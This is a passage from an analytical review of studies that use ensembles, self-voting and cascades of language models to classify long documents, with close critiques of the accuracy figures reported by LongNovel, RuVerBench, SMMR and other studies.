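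Theory does not settle whether models err together more often on longer documents. On LongNovel, the vote scored below the level expected from independent errors by about 5 points at 16,000 tokens, 3 at 32,000, 4 at 64,000 and 2 at 100,000. These gaps give no sign that shared errors become more common with length, although the sets may be too small to show a moderate trend.

### An ensemble that rarely objects

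The other ensemble combines two older models, DeepSeek-v3 and DeepSeek-r1, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its balanced accuracy was one point above the best member at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and equal to it at 64,000 and 100,000. Balanced accuracy hides what happened at 100,000 tokens, where there were 50 summaries of each kind:

| | Faithful summaries passed | Unfaithful summaries caught |
|---|---|---|
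| DeepSeek-v3 | 49 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 49 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Majority vote | 49 of 50 | 19 of 50 |

The vote passed 98% of the faithful summaries but caught only 19 of the 50 unfaithful ones (38%). Claude alone caught 34, so the vote missed at least 15 that Claude had correctly flagged. The vote also removed at least 16 of Claude's false alarms, which left balanced accuracy nearly the same (0.670 for Claude and 0.680 for the vote). But anyone using the ensemble to find unfaithful summaries would have done much better with Claude alone.

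Shared errors explain only part of why the vote missed so many unfaithful summaries. If the three models had erred independently within each class, the vote would still have caught just 45% of them. The main reason is that the two DeepSeek models each caught fewer than half, which violates the condition in Condorcet's jury theorem that each voter be right more often than wrong.

This leniency was milder on shorter texts. DeepSeek-v3 caught 58% of unfaithful summaries at 16,000 tokens, 52% at 32,000, 38% at 64,000 and 36% at 100,000, while the share of faithful summaries it passed rose from 93% to 98%. DeepSeek-r1 showed much the same pattern. A plausible explanation is that when a model cannot find the relevant passage in a long novel, it finds no contradiction and approves the summary. The three newer models did not have this problem, and at 100,000 tokens their vote caught 84% of unfaithful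 summaries and passed 80% of faithful ones.

Some errors may still escape nearly every member. LongNovel also checked whether the models' explanations named the actual error. GPT-5.2-chat named 82.81% of wrong numbers but only 36.25% of events in the wrong order. Wrong order and false causes were hard for all the models tested. If three independent members each noticed a mistake 36% of the time, at least two would notice it only about 30% of the time.

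Prompt layout also affected several members at once. When the summary came before the novel instead of after it, Claude's balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens fell from 0.680 to 0.400, DeepSeek-r1's from 0.640 to 0.570 and GPT-5.2-chat's from 0.810 to 0.780. If all members receive the worse layout, the ensemble starts from lower accuracy, and voting cannot recover the loss they share.

### Labels that models helped to produce

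Models decided the original labels of 232 of the 600 test summaries, including 42 of the 100 at the longest length. Mistakes in those labels could distort the comparison, though purely random ones would do little harm. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, any true difference between the vote and its best member would look 10% smaller than it is.

Mistakes that the labelling models share with the ensemble are more troublesome. Suppose GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all missed that a summary written by GPT-4o had events in the wrong order. They would label the summary faithful, so an ensemble that missed the error would be marked right and a single model that noticed it would be marked wrong. This kind of mislabelling favours answers that models agree on, so it should make voting look more accurate than it is.

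It should also favour GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developers made two of the labelling models, over DeepSeek-v4-flash, but DeepSeek's model still came first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote some of the altered summaries that it later judged, and it is unknown whether this made the errors easier or harder for it to recognize. The human check limits these problems, but it covered only about a third of the test set.

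In LongNovel, changing a single model affected accuracy more than voting did. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on LongNovel's 5,354 training examples, none longer than about 36,000 tokens. The model's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens rose from 0.480 to 0.760, compared with 0.680 for the older ensemble. Some of that improvement may come from learning how models typically insert errors, which would not carry over to other documents. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's score at 100,000 tokens from 0.670 to 0.750 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.670 to 0.610.

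### Context length in a biomedical competition

Galat and Molla-Aliod (2025), in *LLM Ensemble for RAG*, judge ensembles more favourably. They entered BioASQ, an annual competition in answering biomedical questions. Some of the questions require a yes or a no, and answering those from evidence is a form of classification. The amount of evidence varied between phases of the competition. In one phase, the organizers supplied selected snippets. In another, the system had to search article abstracts itself and kept the 300 most relevant.

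The ensemble used Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in different combinations for different entries. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had also supplied a candidate answer, read the candidates, resolved contradictions and wrote a single answer with a confidence score. If the score was below 0.5, it tried again at temperature zero. The system was therefore a layered pipeline rather than a vote.

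With the organizers' snippets, an ensemble of the two Gemini models scored 100%, 100% and 95% in the first three rounds and ranked or tied for first each time. It scored 96% in the fourth and came third. When the system had to find its own evidence, its best entry in the third round scored 73%. Its best entry in the fourth got the top score, 92%, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers found better at extracting evidence from long inputs. A Gemini 2.0 Flash entry scored 88% in that round.

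These differences are smaller than they look. The published percentages fit rounds of only 17 to 26 yes-or-no questions, so 92% and 88% probably differ by one question. The published results also don't list each member's score on the same evidence, so we can't tell how much of the success came from combining models. Galat and Molla-Aliod report that longer inputs, such as full abstracts instead of snippets, generally made answers worse. They attribute this partly to trouble producing well-formed lists and short factual answers, which matters less for yes-or-no answers. For a classifier, selecting the evidence first may help more than adding models that all read the full input.

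A year later, another BioASQ team replaced majority voting with a judging model. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) explains that a judge can penalize an answer the evidence does not support, while a vote counts it like any other. The judge can also choose an answer that most models did not give.

### Repeated votes by one model

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives self-voting a more careful test on long inputs. It introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark released in June 2026. For each item, the model must decide whether an AI agent's output meets one requirement, such as reading a file before editing it. The benchmark has 843 items based on records of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens, and 1,615 based on research reports, which average 7,100.

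Its labels are more reliable than LongNovel's. Two groups of people labelled every item separately, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The work took about 500 hours.

To test voting, Peng and colleagues ran each of six models nine times at temperature 1 on a fifth of the items. The table shows the percentage-point gain in balanced accuracy on the coding records, compared with a single run of the same model at temperature 1.

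| Model | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Three votes gained 1.6 points on average, and nine votes gained no more. On the shorter research reports, nine votes gained 0.3 to 0.9 points.

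The decline of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, shows which errors repeated sampling can remove. Peng and colleagues split the coding items by how often the model was right across its nine runs. On 80.2% of items it was right more often than not, and voting raised its accuracy to almost 100%. On the other 19.8% it was usually wrong. A single run was right on 10.5% of those items, a vote of three on 6.5% and a vote of seven on 2.4%. (A vote of nine was right on none, by definition.) The first few added votes gain more accuracy on the first group than they lose on the second, but after that the losses can outweigh the gains.

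Repeated sampling removes occasional errors, such as overlooking a tool call on one run in four or sometimes losing track of the instructions, but it cannot remove a misreading the model makes consistently. For example, one RuVerBench item required the agent to answer in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro approved an answer in English because the user had written in English.

Long inputs can cause consistent errors because models tend to favour some positions in a text over others. *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems* (2024) tested self-voting and related methods with eight models of the GPT-4o generation. The methods brought no significant improvement in 53 of 56 pairings of a model with a long-document task. To find out why, the researchers hid one relevant document among up to 30 and asked the models to identify it. When it came last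 of 30, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, seven of the eight samples chose the first document. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 16 improved answer accuracy by less than one point.

Newer models may be one reason Peng and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Another may be that their task needs only a yes or a no, while most of the 2024 tasks asked for written answers or summaries, which are harder to combine. They also compared voting with a single run at temperature 1, which makes random errors that a run at temperature zero might avoid, so some of the measured gain may only undo randomness the researchers introduced.

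To save money, users often ask a model to check several requirements in one reading. On RuVerBench's coding records, every model with reported results for four or five requirements per call scored 15 to 36 points lower than when it checked them one at a time. Someone who can afford five readings of a long record should probably give each of five questions its own reading before using all five to collect votes on one question.

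### Self-voting compared with mixing models

DeepSeek-v4-flash appears in both LongNovel and RuVerBench, which allows a rough comparison. Running it three times and voting gained 3.3 points on RuVerBench's coding records, which average 49,400 tokens. Combining it with GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained half a point on LongNovel's 32,000-token novels and nothing on its 64,000-token ones. Both methods require three readings of the document. On this evidence, a user who already knows that DeepSeek's model is the strongest would do better to run it three times than to add two weaker models.

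The two studies used different tasks and baselines, though, and LongNovel's baseline was a run at temperature zero. Neither study compared the two methods on the same documents. Mixing models looks better for a user who does not know which one is best, because LongNovel's newer vote beat the average of its three members by 4.5 to 7.3 points at every length.

RuVerBench also contains a hint that stronger and more evenly matched models would gain more from a joint vote. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 85.0. The errors of any two of these models overlapped by 20.6% on average. If that figure is shared errors divided by all errors either model made, it is about three times the 7% expected of independent models with error rates around 13%, but it would still mean that most errors were not shared.

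Peng and colleagues found a reason in how the models behaved. On coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict, often treating optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The strict model and the two permissive ones therefore make different mistakes, but the permissive pair would outvote the strict one whenever both overlooked the same step, much as the two DeepSeek models outvoted Claude in LongNovel. Peng and colleagues did not run a vote among the three, so the size of any gain is unknown.

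### Which generations of models the evidence covers

Tests of voting on long inputs only cover models up to about the first half of 2026. The newest ensemble member in LongNovel is DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the self-voting results in RuVerBench come from models of the same period. Research teams already use panels of newer models. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 judge each case separately, and GPT-6 Astra settles any disagreement. However, the paper does not compare the panel with its best member.

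At least one study has tested newer single models on long inputs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) had models choose the better of two responses to inputs of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. On 216 items, GPT-5.6 was right about 82% of the time, Anthropic's Opus 72% and its smaller Haiku 71%. Even if the three erred independently, a majority vote would be right only about 85% of the time. Because GPT-5.6 is so far ahead of the other two, a modest overlap in their errors would cancel that gain.

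Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, had 22 open models decide which full scientific papers to include in a review. Some models that were smaller or had short context windows gave a usable yes or no only about 40% of the time, so the researchers added another model to turn free-form replies into labels. The gain they report from voting is for titles and abstracts, not full papers. On that task, a panel of five model configurations at its best threshold scored 0.808 on F2, a measure that weighs missed papers more heavily than false alarms, compared with 0.786 for the best single configuration.

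Agreement within a panel may be useful even when the vote is not more accurate. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), five models used records of AI agents to judge how the agents handled risk. Unanimous verdicts matched the reference label 97.7% of the time. The panel reached only a majority on 140 of the 243 records, and on those the best single judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 60.7% of the time. A user could accept the unanimous labels and send the rest to a person, although at that rate the person would have to read more than half of the records.

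Tests on long inputs are scarce partly because few long documents have reliable labels. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) looked for legal datasets for judging whether a document supports a given statement, and found none with documents longer than about 12,000 tokens. Even the shortest texts in LongNovel are longer than that.

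## Systems that mix large and small models

Mixed systems aim to make ensembles cheaper by using small models, either as extra members or as a first stage that passes on only the doubtful documents. In *A Layered Multi-Expert Framework for Long-Context Mental Health Assessments*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2025) present one such system, Stacked Multi-Model Reasoning (SMMR), as a way to also reduce hallucinations on long documents. They built it to screen interview transcripts for depression. Their results support a much narrower claim, because the system ended up relying on large commercial models and the researchers never measured hallucination.

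### How Stacked Multi-Model Reasoning works

SMMR is a layered pipeline:

1. In the first layer, several small or specialized models each read the document and give an assessment. All the assessments count equally.
2. In each middle layer, several models with long context windows receive the previous layer's assessments, try to resolve the differences, and pass on their own.
3. In the last layer, a single model that the researchers consider reliable turns the remaining assessments into one verdict.

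After each layer, the system measures accuracy, F1 and average error. If they have improved by more than a set threshold, it adds another layer. If not, it stops and returns the result of the layer that scored best.

Tang and colleagues describe early layers that handle short subtasks, but in their experiments every layer processed the entire transcript. Their pseudocode gives later models only the earlier assessments, whereas their prompts also include the transcript. Including it is better, because a model without it could not tell whether an earlier model had invented a symptom. They also assume that nobody knows in advance which model is best, yet their last layer requires someone to choose a reliable one.

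Under the interview prompt, a model must score eight symptoms from 0 to 3, add up the scores, and consider the assessments of three other models. The prompt allows an explanation of up to 600 tokens but limits the entire response to 100. A model that stays within both limits has about twelve tokens per symptom, so the next layer receives very little reasoning to check.

The published results do not include the ensemble's small models. In a pilot test, most outputs of a small Mistral model running on local hardware were invalid or incomplete. Tang and colleagues attributed this to the model's context window and the specialized subject, and used only GPT models afterward. They do not list which GPT models they used in each layer.

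### What the interviews show

The main data are 187 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, in which people talk to an animated interviewer operated by a human. Each person also filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms scored from 0 to 24. The models estimate that score from the transcript, and an estimate of 10 or more is classified as depression. The transcripts fit whole into GPT-3.5-turbo's input, so they are at most about 16,000 tokens long, the length of LongNovel's shortest texts.

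The table compares SMMR with each model used alone. The last two columns give the average error in the estimated PHQ-8 total.

| Interviews | Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with SMMR | Balanced accuracy alone | Balanced accuracy with SMMR | Error alone | Error with SMMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (105) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 5.23 | 4.19 |
| Training (105) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
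| Validation (35) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 4.86 | 3.29 |
| Validation (35) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 2.54 | 2.43 |
| Test (47) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 6.04 | 4.22 |
| Test (47) | GPT-4-turbo | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 3.21 | 3.76 |

GPT-3.5-turbo gained about 20 points on the validation and test interviews, but it started from a very low level. On the test interviews, a program that always answered "not depressed" would have been right 70% of the time. The published scores imply these counts:

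| | Found, of 14 people scoring 10 or more | Wrongly flagged, of 33 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone | 14 | 21 |
| SMMR with GPT-3.5-turbo | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 11 | 8 |
| SMMR with GPT-4-turbo | 13 | 8 |

GPT-3.5-turbo alone classified 35 of the 47 people as depressed. SMMR halved the model's false positives, but this only raised its accuracy to the level of GPT-4-turbo's. A simple correction for GPT-3.5-turbo's overly high scores, fitted on the training interviews, might have achieved some of the same improvement.

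With SMMR, GPT-4-turbo, the best single model in the comparison, got two more of the 47 verdicts right than it did alone. Even if those two were the only verdicts that changed, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided half the time. On the test interviews, SMMR raised the average error of GPT-4-turbo's severity estimates from 3.21 to 3.76 points.

The stopping rule makes even this small gain uncertain. The rule depends on accuracy, which a system can calculate only when it has the correct labels, so it cannot determine when to stop on a new patient. It can only be used to fix the number of layers in advance, and Tang and colleagues do not say which interviews they used for that. If they chose the best layer separately on each set, the test labels influenced the test score. Suppose three layers all have a true accuracy of 77% and their results are correlated at 0.5. On 47 interviews,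 the best of the three would score nearly 81% on average by chance, which is about what SMMR scored with GPT-4-turbo.

The comparison also does not control for the number of model calls. An SMMR verdict takes at least four, because its prompt includes three earlier assessments, but Tang and colleagues compare it with a single model's baseline. They did not test whether four runs of GPT-4-turbo would have done as well.

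### The case studies and the claim about hallucination

Tang and colleagues also tested SMMR on 48 case studies from textbooks and clinical literature. The models had to decide whether the person described had a mental health problem. One case, only about a hundred words long, describes a soldier in Iraq who has been drinking mouthwash and accuses his superior officer of putting poisonous ants in his helmet.

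SMMR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.93 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.95 to 0.93 and GPT-4's from 0.92 to 0.91. The scores imply that nearly everyone in the case studies had a disorder, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored around 0.90 or better.

SMMR helped models give usable answers. GPT-4o alone gave a valid answer in 92% of cases, or about 44 of 48, and with SMMR it gave one in every case. If the accuracy figures exclude invalid answers, GPT-4o alone was right in about 42 cases and SMMR in about 45. But a format check with a retry would probably do the same at lower cost.

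Neither experiment measured hallucination, which would have required checking whether the transcript supported the models' reasons. The researchers instead treated higher accuracy as evidence of fewer hallucinations, for example when GPT-3.5-turbo's validation accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.80. That inference is especially weak here because the correct label comes from a questionnaire that the models never saw. If a person reports poor sleep on the form but does not mention it in the interview, a verdict of "not depressed" could fit the transcript well and still count as wrong.

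Tang's doctoral dissertation, *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being* (2026), repeats the SMMR results without adding a measure of hallucination. It also reports experiments with single models on the same 47 test interviews. GPT-4 alone scored 0.85 with no background material, 0.81 with the PHQ-8 guidelines, 0.92 with the guidelines and a psychiatric diagnostic manual, and 0.96 when it also received training interviews. All four scores are higher than SMMR's best result of 0.80.

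These figures are not directly comparable with SMMR's, because GPT-4 saw only the interviewees' side of the conversation and rated the likelihood of a disorder from 1 to 7. Tang then chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on all 187 interviews, including the test set. Still, using different background material changed GPT-4's accuracy by 15 points, far more than adding layers changed GPT-4-turbo's.

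Another experiment in the dissertation suggests how a model in a layered pipeline might respond to an earlier model's answer. GPT-4 first estimated PHQ-8 totals in two stages, ending with an average error of 3.53 points. Tang then showed it another evaluator's total, which came from the dataset and so was presumably correct, and asked whether it agreed. The average error fell to 1.57. Tang interprets the remaining differences as a sign of independent judgment, but the fall also suggests that GPT-4 moved a long way towards the number it was shown. In a pipeline, that number could come from a weak early member, and the experiment does not show how far GPT-4 would have followed a wrong one.

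### Why small members struggle with long documents

The Mistral model's failure in the pilot is typical of small models given long inputs. Some reject the document, some process only the beginning, and some stop following the instructions, as Llama-3.1-8B did on LongNovel's longer texts.

*To Jev or Not to Jev*, a recent paper, tests inexpensive "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. The test uses the task described earlier, choosing between two responses, on all 243 long inputs. Guessing would be right half the time. In the first column of results below, a rejected input counts as wrong.

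| Model | Right, all 243 items | Right, items answered | What happened on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra | 45.9% | 73.8% | Rejected most items of 32,000 tokens or more |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 45.5% | 70.4% | Rejected most items of 32,000 tokens or more |
| Kev-4B | 55.6% | 62.5% | Could not take 27 items, mostly the longest |
| Clef-flash | 30.9% | 43.9% | Rejected 72 items as too long |

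A small model's accuracy can fall quickly well within its context limit. Kev-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, was right 78% of the time at 4,000 tokens, statistically indistinguishable from the large models. At 8,000 tokens its accuracy was about 20 points lower, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. Jev 1.14, another cheap model, did better. It was right on 70.8% of the 243 items, about level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.8% but more than ten points behind GPT-5.6.

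An ensemble member that rejects a document is less dangerous than one that answers badly, because a program can detect the rejection and send the document elsewhere, while a bad answer looks like any other vote. Suppose two members are each right 80% of the time and err independently, and a third guesses at random and is right half the time. The third decides only when the first two disagree, so the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as either good member alone. If the third is right only 44% of the time, as Clef-flash was on the items it answered, the majority's accuracy falls to 78%.

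Truncation is harder to notice, because a model given only the first page still returns a normal label. The first page may be enough for assigning a topic, but it is useless for checking a summary against an event in the last chapter.

### Splitting the document among small encoders

Small models can avoid these limits if each one reads only a short piece of the document. Liu and colleagues built such a system to detect hallucinations in summaries of book chapters. It uses RoBERTa, an encoder, which turns a passage into a list of numbers instead of writing an answer. Such encoders can usually read at most 512 tokens. The chapters average 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505.

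The system divides the chapter into up to 32 chunks of 256 tokens and the summary into up to 8. RoBERTa encodes each chunk separately. Another layer compares all the encoded chunks, learns which ones matter for the decision, and combines them into a single representation. The system uses this representation to predict whether the summary contains a hallucination. The researchers trained all the parts together on 1,000 examples.

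Letting each chunk vote on the label would not work. If a summary contains one false claim about a battle, the many chunks of the chapter that do not mention the battle would outvote the few that do. Combining the encodings before making any decision avoids this and also allows evidence from two distant chunks to count together.

Liu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 67.22% for their encoder system and 57.42% for a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini. RefChecker, which used GPT-4o-mini to split the summary into claims and check each one against the chapter, scored 53.99%. Splitting the summary therefore did not help when the same model had to find the evidence in a long text. The encoder system processed 18.6 items per second on eight graphics processors, compared with 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service.

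However, another table in the same paper is inconsistent with an advantage this large. It gives the encoder system a precision of 54.50% and a recall of 73.19%. Since 52% of the test summaries contain hallucinations, those figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 53.5%, barely better than guessing. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives about 52%. The two tables therefore cannot describe the same predictions, and only the more favourable one shows a clear gain.

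The errors may also have been too easy to detect. GPT-4o created them by adding or rewriting one sentence per summary. In one example, it changed the description of mercenary armies in a summary of Machiavelli's *The Prince* from useless to essential. The next sentences still explained why mercenaries are unreliable, so a model could have spotted the mistake without reading the chapter. Liu and colleagues did not report how well their system works from the summary alone. They also tested nothing longer than a chapter, although they calculate that one layer of their design could handle 512 chunks of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens.

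### An ensemble of cheap models for legal questions

On shorter texts, mixed ensembles sometimes do very well. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) describes a system that directs people with legal problems to the right kind of lawyer. It takes a weighted vote among three inexpensive language models (GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small), a keyword matcher and an older text classifier called Spot. The input is a person's description of their problem, which averages 74 words.

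The ensemble scored 97.37% on 419 real queries to the Oregon State Bar. Its best member, Mistral Small, scored 87.83%, so the gain was unusually large. GPT-5, which was not a member, scored 96.66% at more than three times the cost.

Two features of the task probably helped. The taxonomy has 244 categories, so members that misclassify a query will often choose different wrong categories, which splits the incorrect votes. With only two labels, such as "faithful" and "unfaithful", all members that are wrong agree. The scoring was also lenient. The system could return two categories and received full credit if either was correct, so when members disagreed it could sometimes return both answers, which a single-label classifier cannot do.

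The ensemble's lead over GPT-5 is too small to show that it is more accurate. The 0.71-point difference amounts to three queries, and Steenhuis examined the ensemble's 11 errors and found that four were probably mistakes by the human annotators. The weights came from each member's performance on "the training dataset", but the paper describes no queries apart from the 419. If the weights were tuned on queries that are also in the test, the ensemble had an advantage over GPT-5. The evidence better supports the claim that cheap models together can roughly match an expensive one on short texts with many categories.

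It is also unclear whether the two weakest members contributed anything. The keyword matcher scored 54.18% and Spot 59.43%, and Steenhuis does not report the ensemble's score without them.

### Cascades from a small model to a larger one

Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2026), in *Call My Big Sibling (CMBS)*, tested a cascade on 13 datasets of short texts, with average lengths ranging from 10 to 234 words. RoBERTa, trained on labelled examples of each task, classifies every text first. If its confidence is below a threshold, usually around 90%, the text goes to Llama 3.1 8B, which is larger but still small by current standards.

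The table shows six of the data sets, with Llama untrained on the task. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, in percent.

| Texts | Average words | RoBERTa alone | Llama alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 234 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews, 2024 | 46 | 93.7 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| SemEval tweets | 20 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| DBLP research articles | 141 | 81.9 | 53.7 | 81.9 |
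| ACM research articles | 64 | 70.7 | 35.6 | 70.5 |
| WebKB web pages | 209 | 82.3 | 41.9 | 82.1 |

On the first three tasks, which ask whether a text is positive or negative, the cascade beat both of its models. The two models were equally good on IMDB reviews, but the cascade scored a point higher than either. On the tweets, Llama was weaker overall but still improved the result. The last three tasks ask for a topic, and Llama was so much weaker on them that it added nothing. The cascade hardly lost anything either, probably because Andrade and colleagues chose the threshold on separate validation data, which can limit how many texts reach a bad second model.

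Using the untrained Llama added only about 8% to RoBERTa's running time. The researchers also tried training Llama on part of the data, which helped on topics, raising the cascade's score on ACM articles from 70.5 to 74.7. But the partly trained Llama scored 74.6 by itself, and training and running it took slightly less time than building the whole cascade (18,539 seconds compared with 19,349). The savings that Andrade and colleagues report for that version therefore come from using fewer training examples, not from using RoBERTa for the easy texts.

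*To Jev or Not to Jev* tests cascades with a much stronger second stage, Claude Opus 5.5. The tasks are again to choose the better response, but to ordinary prompts rather than long documents. On LLMBar, a benchmark of how well responses follow instructions, Opus alone was right 91.7% of the time. A cascade that started with pplx-decider 1.2, a good decision model, matched that figure while sending only 17% of items to Opus. A cascade that started with Kev-4B sent 80% and was right 91.0% of the time.

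Kev-4B's confidence was a poor indicator of whether its answers were correct. A standard measure is the probability that a model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across five benchmarks, Kev-4B scored between 0.63 and 0.81 on this measure, and pplx-decider scored between 0.71 and 0.90. A cascade that starts with a model whose confidence is unreliable must either run many unnecessary second readings or accept many confident mistakes.

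### A small model that is better than a large one

A model's size can be a poor guide to how much weight it should have in an ensemble. *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a system that finds hallucinations in texts that other models wrote about images. It averages the probabilities from a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task and a model with about 400 billion parameters that was only prompted. The texts are short, averaging about 92 tokens in the validation data.

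The score is a correlation between the system's output and human annotations, with 1 being perfect. On the validation data, the small model scored 0.467, the large one 0.287 and the ensemble 0.470, so adding the large model barely helped. When the system also had to name the type of hallucination, the ensemble did slightly worse than the small model alone. On the hidden test data, the large model improved to 0.355, and combining the two added about 0.03 to the small model's 0.454.

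Schwartz attributes the difference to less reliable validation labels. Under the scoring rules, a system that marks nothing still gets some credit, and the large model scored no better than that on the validation data. On the test data, which the organizers had prepared separately, it scored about 0.07 above that floor and could contribute to the combined system. This explanation is plausible but untested. Both models also belong to the Qwen family, and Schwartz trained each version only once.

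The ensemble's score depended heavily on the weights. The final system gave the small model 80% of the weight. In an earlier comparison on the validation data, the small model, the better member, scored 0.457 alone. The ensemble scored 0.462 with 80% of the weight on the small model but only 0.330 with equal weights, more than a quarter below the small model's own score.

### When a weaker member adds information

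In a cascade, overall accuracy is the wrong basis for choosing the second member. Let *s* be the share of documents that the first model passes on, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracy of the first and second models on those documents only. Passing them on then changes overall accuracy by

gain = *s*(*a*₂ − *a*₁)

Suppose a first model is right on 90% of all documents but only 60% of the tenth on which its confidence is lowest. If a second model that is right on 85% of all documents, and on 75% of that tenth, classifies that tenth instead, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%. If the second model is right on only 50% of that tenth, accuracy falls to 89%. Llama could help on tweets despite being weaker overall because it apparently did better than RoBERTa on the tweets where RoBERTa had low confidence.

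In a vote, the same comparison applies to the documents where weaker members overrule the best one, as in the earlier example with members at 85%, 65% and 65%.

A weaker model can also seem to add more information than it does, because it gets some of the stronger model's errors right by chance. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is correct, Opus was right on 94.4% of items. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports that a perfect rule for choosing between Opus and Kev-4B would have reached 98.4%. A perfect rule for choosing between Opus and a coin toss would reach 97.2%, since the coin would be right on half of the items Opus got wrong. Only about one point of Kev-4B's apparent four-point benefit is therefore more than luck. The real cascade, which had no perfect rule, was right on 89.5% of items, worse than Opus alone.

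Users therefore need labelled documents to find out whether a weaker member helps, and those documents should resemble the ones they intend to classify. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, a confidence threshold chosen on a small sample led Jev 1.14 to send no items to Opus. The cascade was right on 82.0% of items, while Opus alone would have been right on 90.5%. Similarly, a user who tested Kev-4B only on 4,000-token documents would find it nearly as good as the large models and would miss how much worse it becomes at 8,000.

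## Studies on shorter texts that report fewer hallucinations

The strongest claims for ensembles come from studies of news items, medical notes, abstracts and quiz questions, all short enough for each model in the ensemble to process in full. Kamen and Kamen report that ten models together come close to human experts at categorizing such texts. They recommend the method for legal classification and regulatory compliance, where documents are often far longer. Whether the results apply to long documents depends on which errors the ensembles corrected. In the study with the largest gain, these errors were mostly surplus labels.

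### Ten models and 698 advertising categories

Kamen and Kamen (November 2025) had ten models sort 8,660 texts into 698 categories that advertisers use to describe web content. The categories form a four-level hierarchy (for example, "Fiction" is under "Books and Literature"), and a text can belong to more than one category. The best single model, Claude 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.55 against human experts' labels. Two models together scored 0.73, five scored 0.82 and all ten scored 0.92.

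The ensemble gives each category a relevance score, the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

relevance = share of models that chose it × (its level ÷ number of levels) × proximity

Proximity measures how closely the category is related to the other models' choices. The ensemble returns every category that scores at least 0.65.

Kamen and Kamen illustrate the rule with a passage of about 230 words that excerpts and describes a fantasy novel. Nine of the ten models chose "Books and Literature" and "Fiction", and six chose "Young Adult Literature". No other category got more than two votes. Mistral's model added "Science" and "Genetics", presumably because a character exclaims "It's genetic!" The ensemble returned "Fiction" and "Young Adult Literature", the same labels the experts chose.

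However, the published rule cannot produce that result. No factor can exceed 1, so "Fiction" can score at most 0.9 and "Young Adult Literature" at most 0.6, which is below the threshold. The paper gives their scores as 1.00 and 0.79. If "Fiction" is on the second of the four levels, it can score at most 0.45, and the ensemble would reject it too. The paper also lists versions of the rule that average the three factors, but an average cannot reach 1.00 when one factor is 0.9. A rescaling step that the paper leaves out might explain the scores.

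A simple majority vote would keep "Books and Literature", "Fiction" and "Young Adult Literature" here, and dropping the parent category would leave the experts' two labels. But four of the ten models, including Claude 3.5, chose exactly those three categories on their own. In this example, a vote would discard the other models' stray labels but would not improve on the best single model.

### Accuracy figures that contradict their own formula

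Kamen and Kamen define accuracy as the number of correct labels divided by the total of correct, wrongly added and missed labels. Recall is the same number divided by the total of correct and missed labels only, so accuracy can never be higher than recall. Yet at the strictest threshold they report an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.45. The last column below shows the accuracy that their formula gives for their reported precision and recall.

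| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Reported accuracy | Accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.65 (chosen) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
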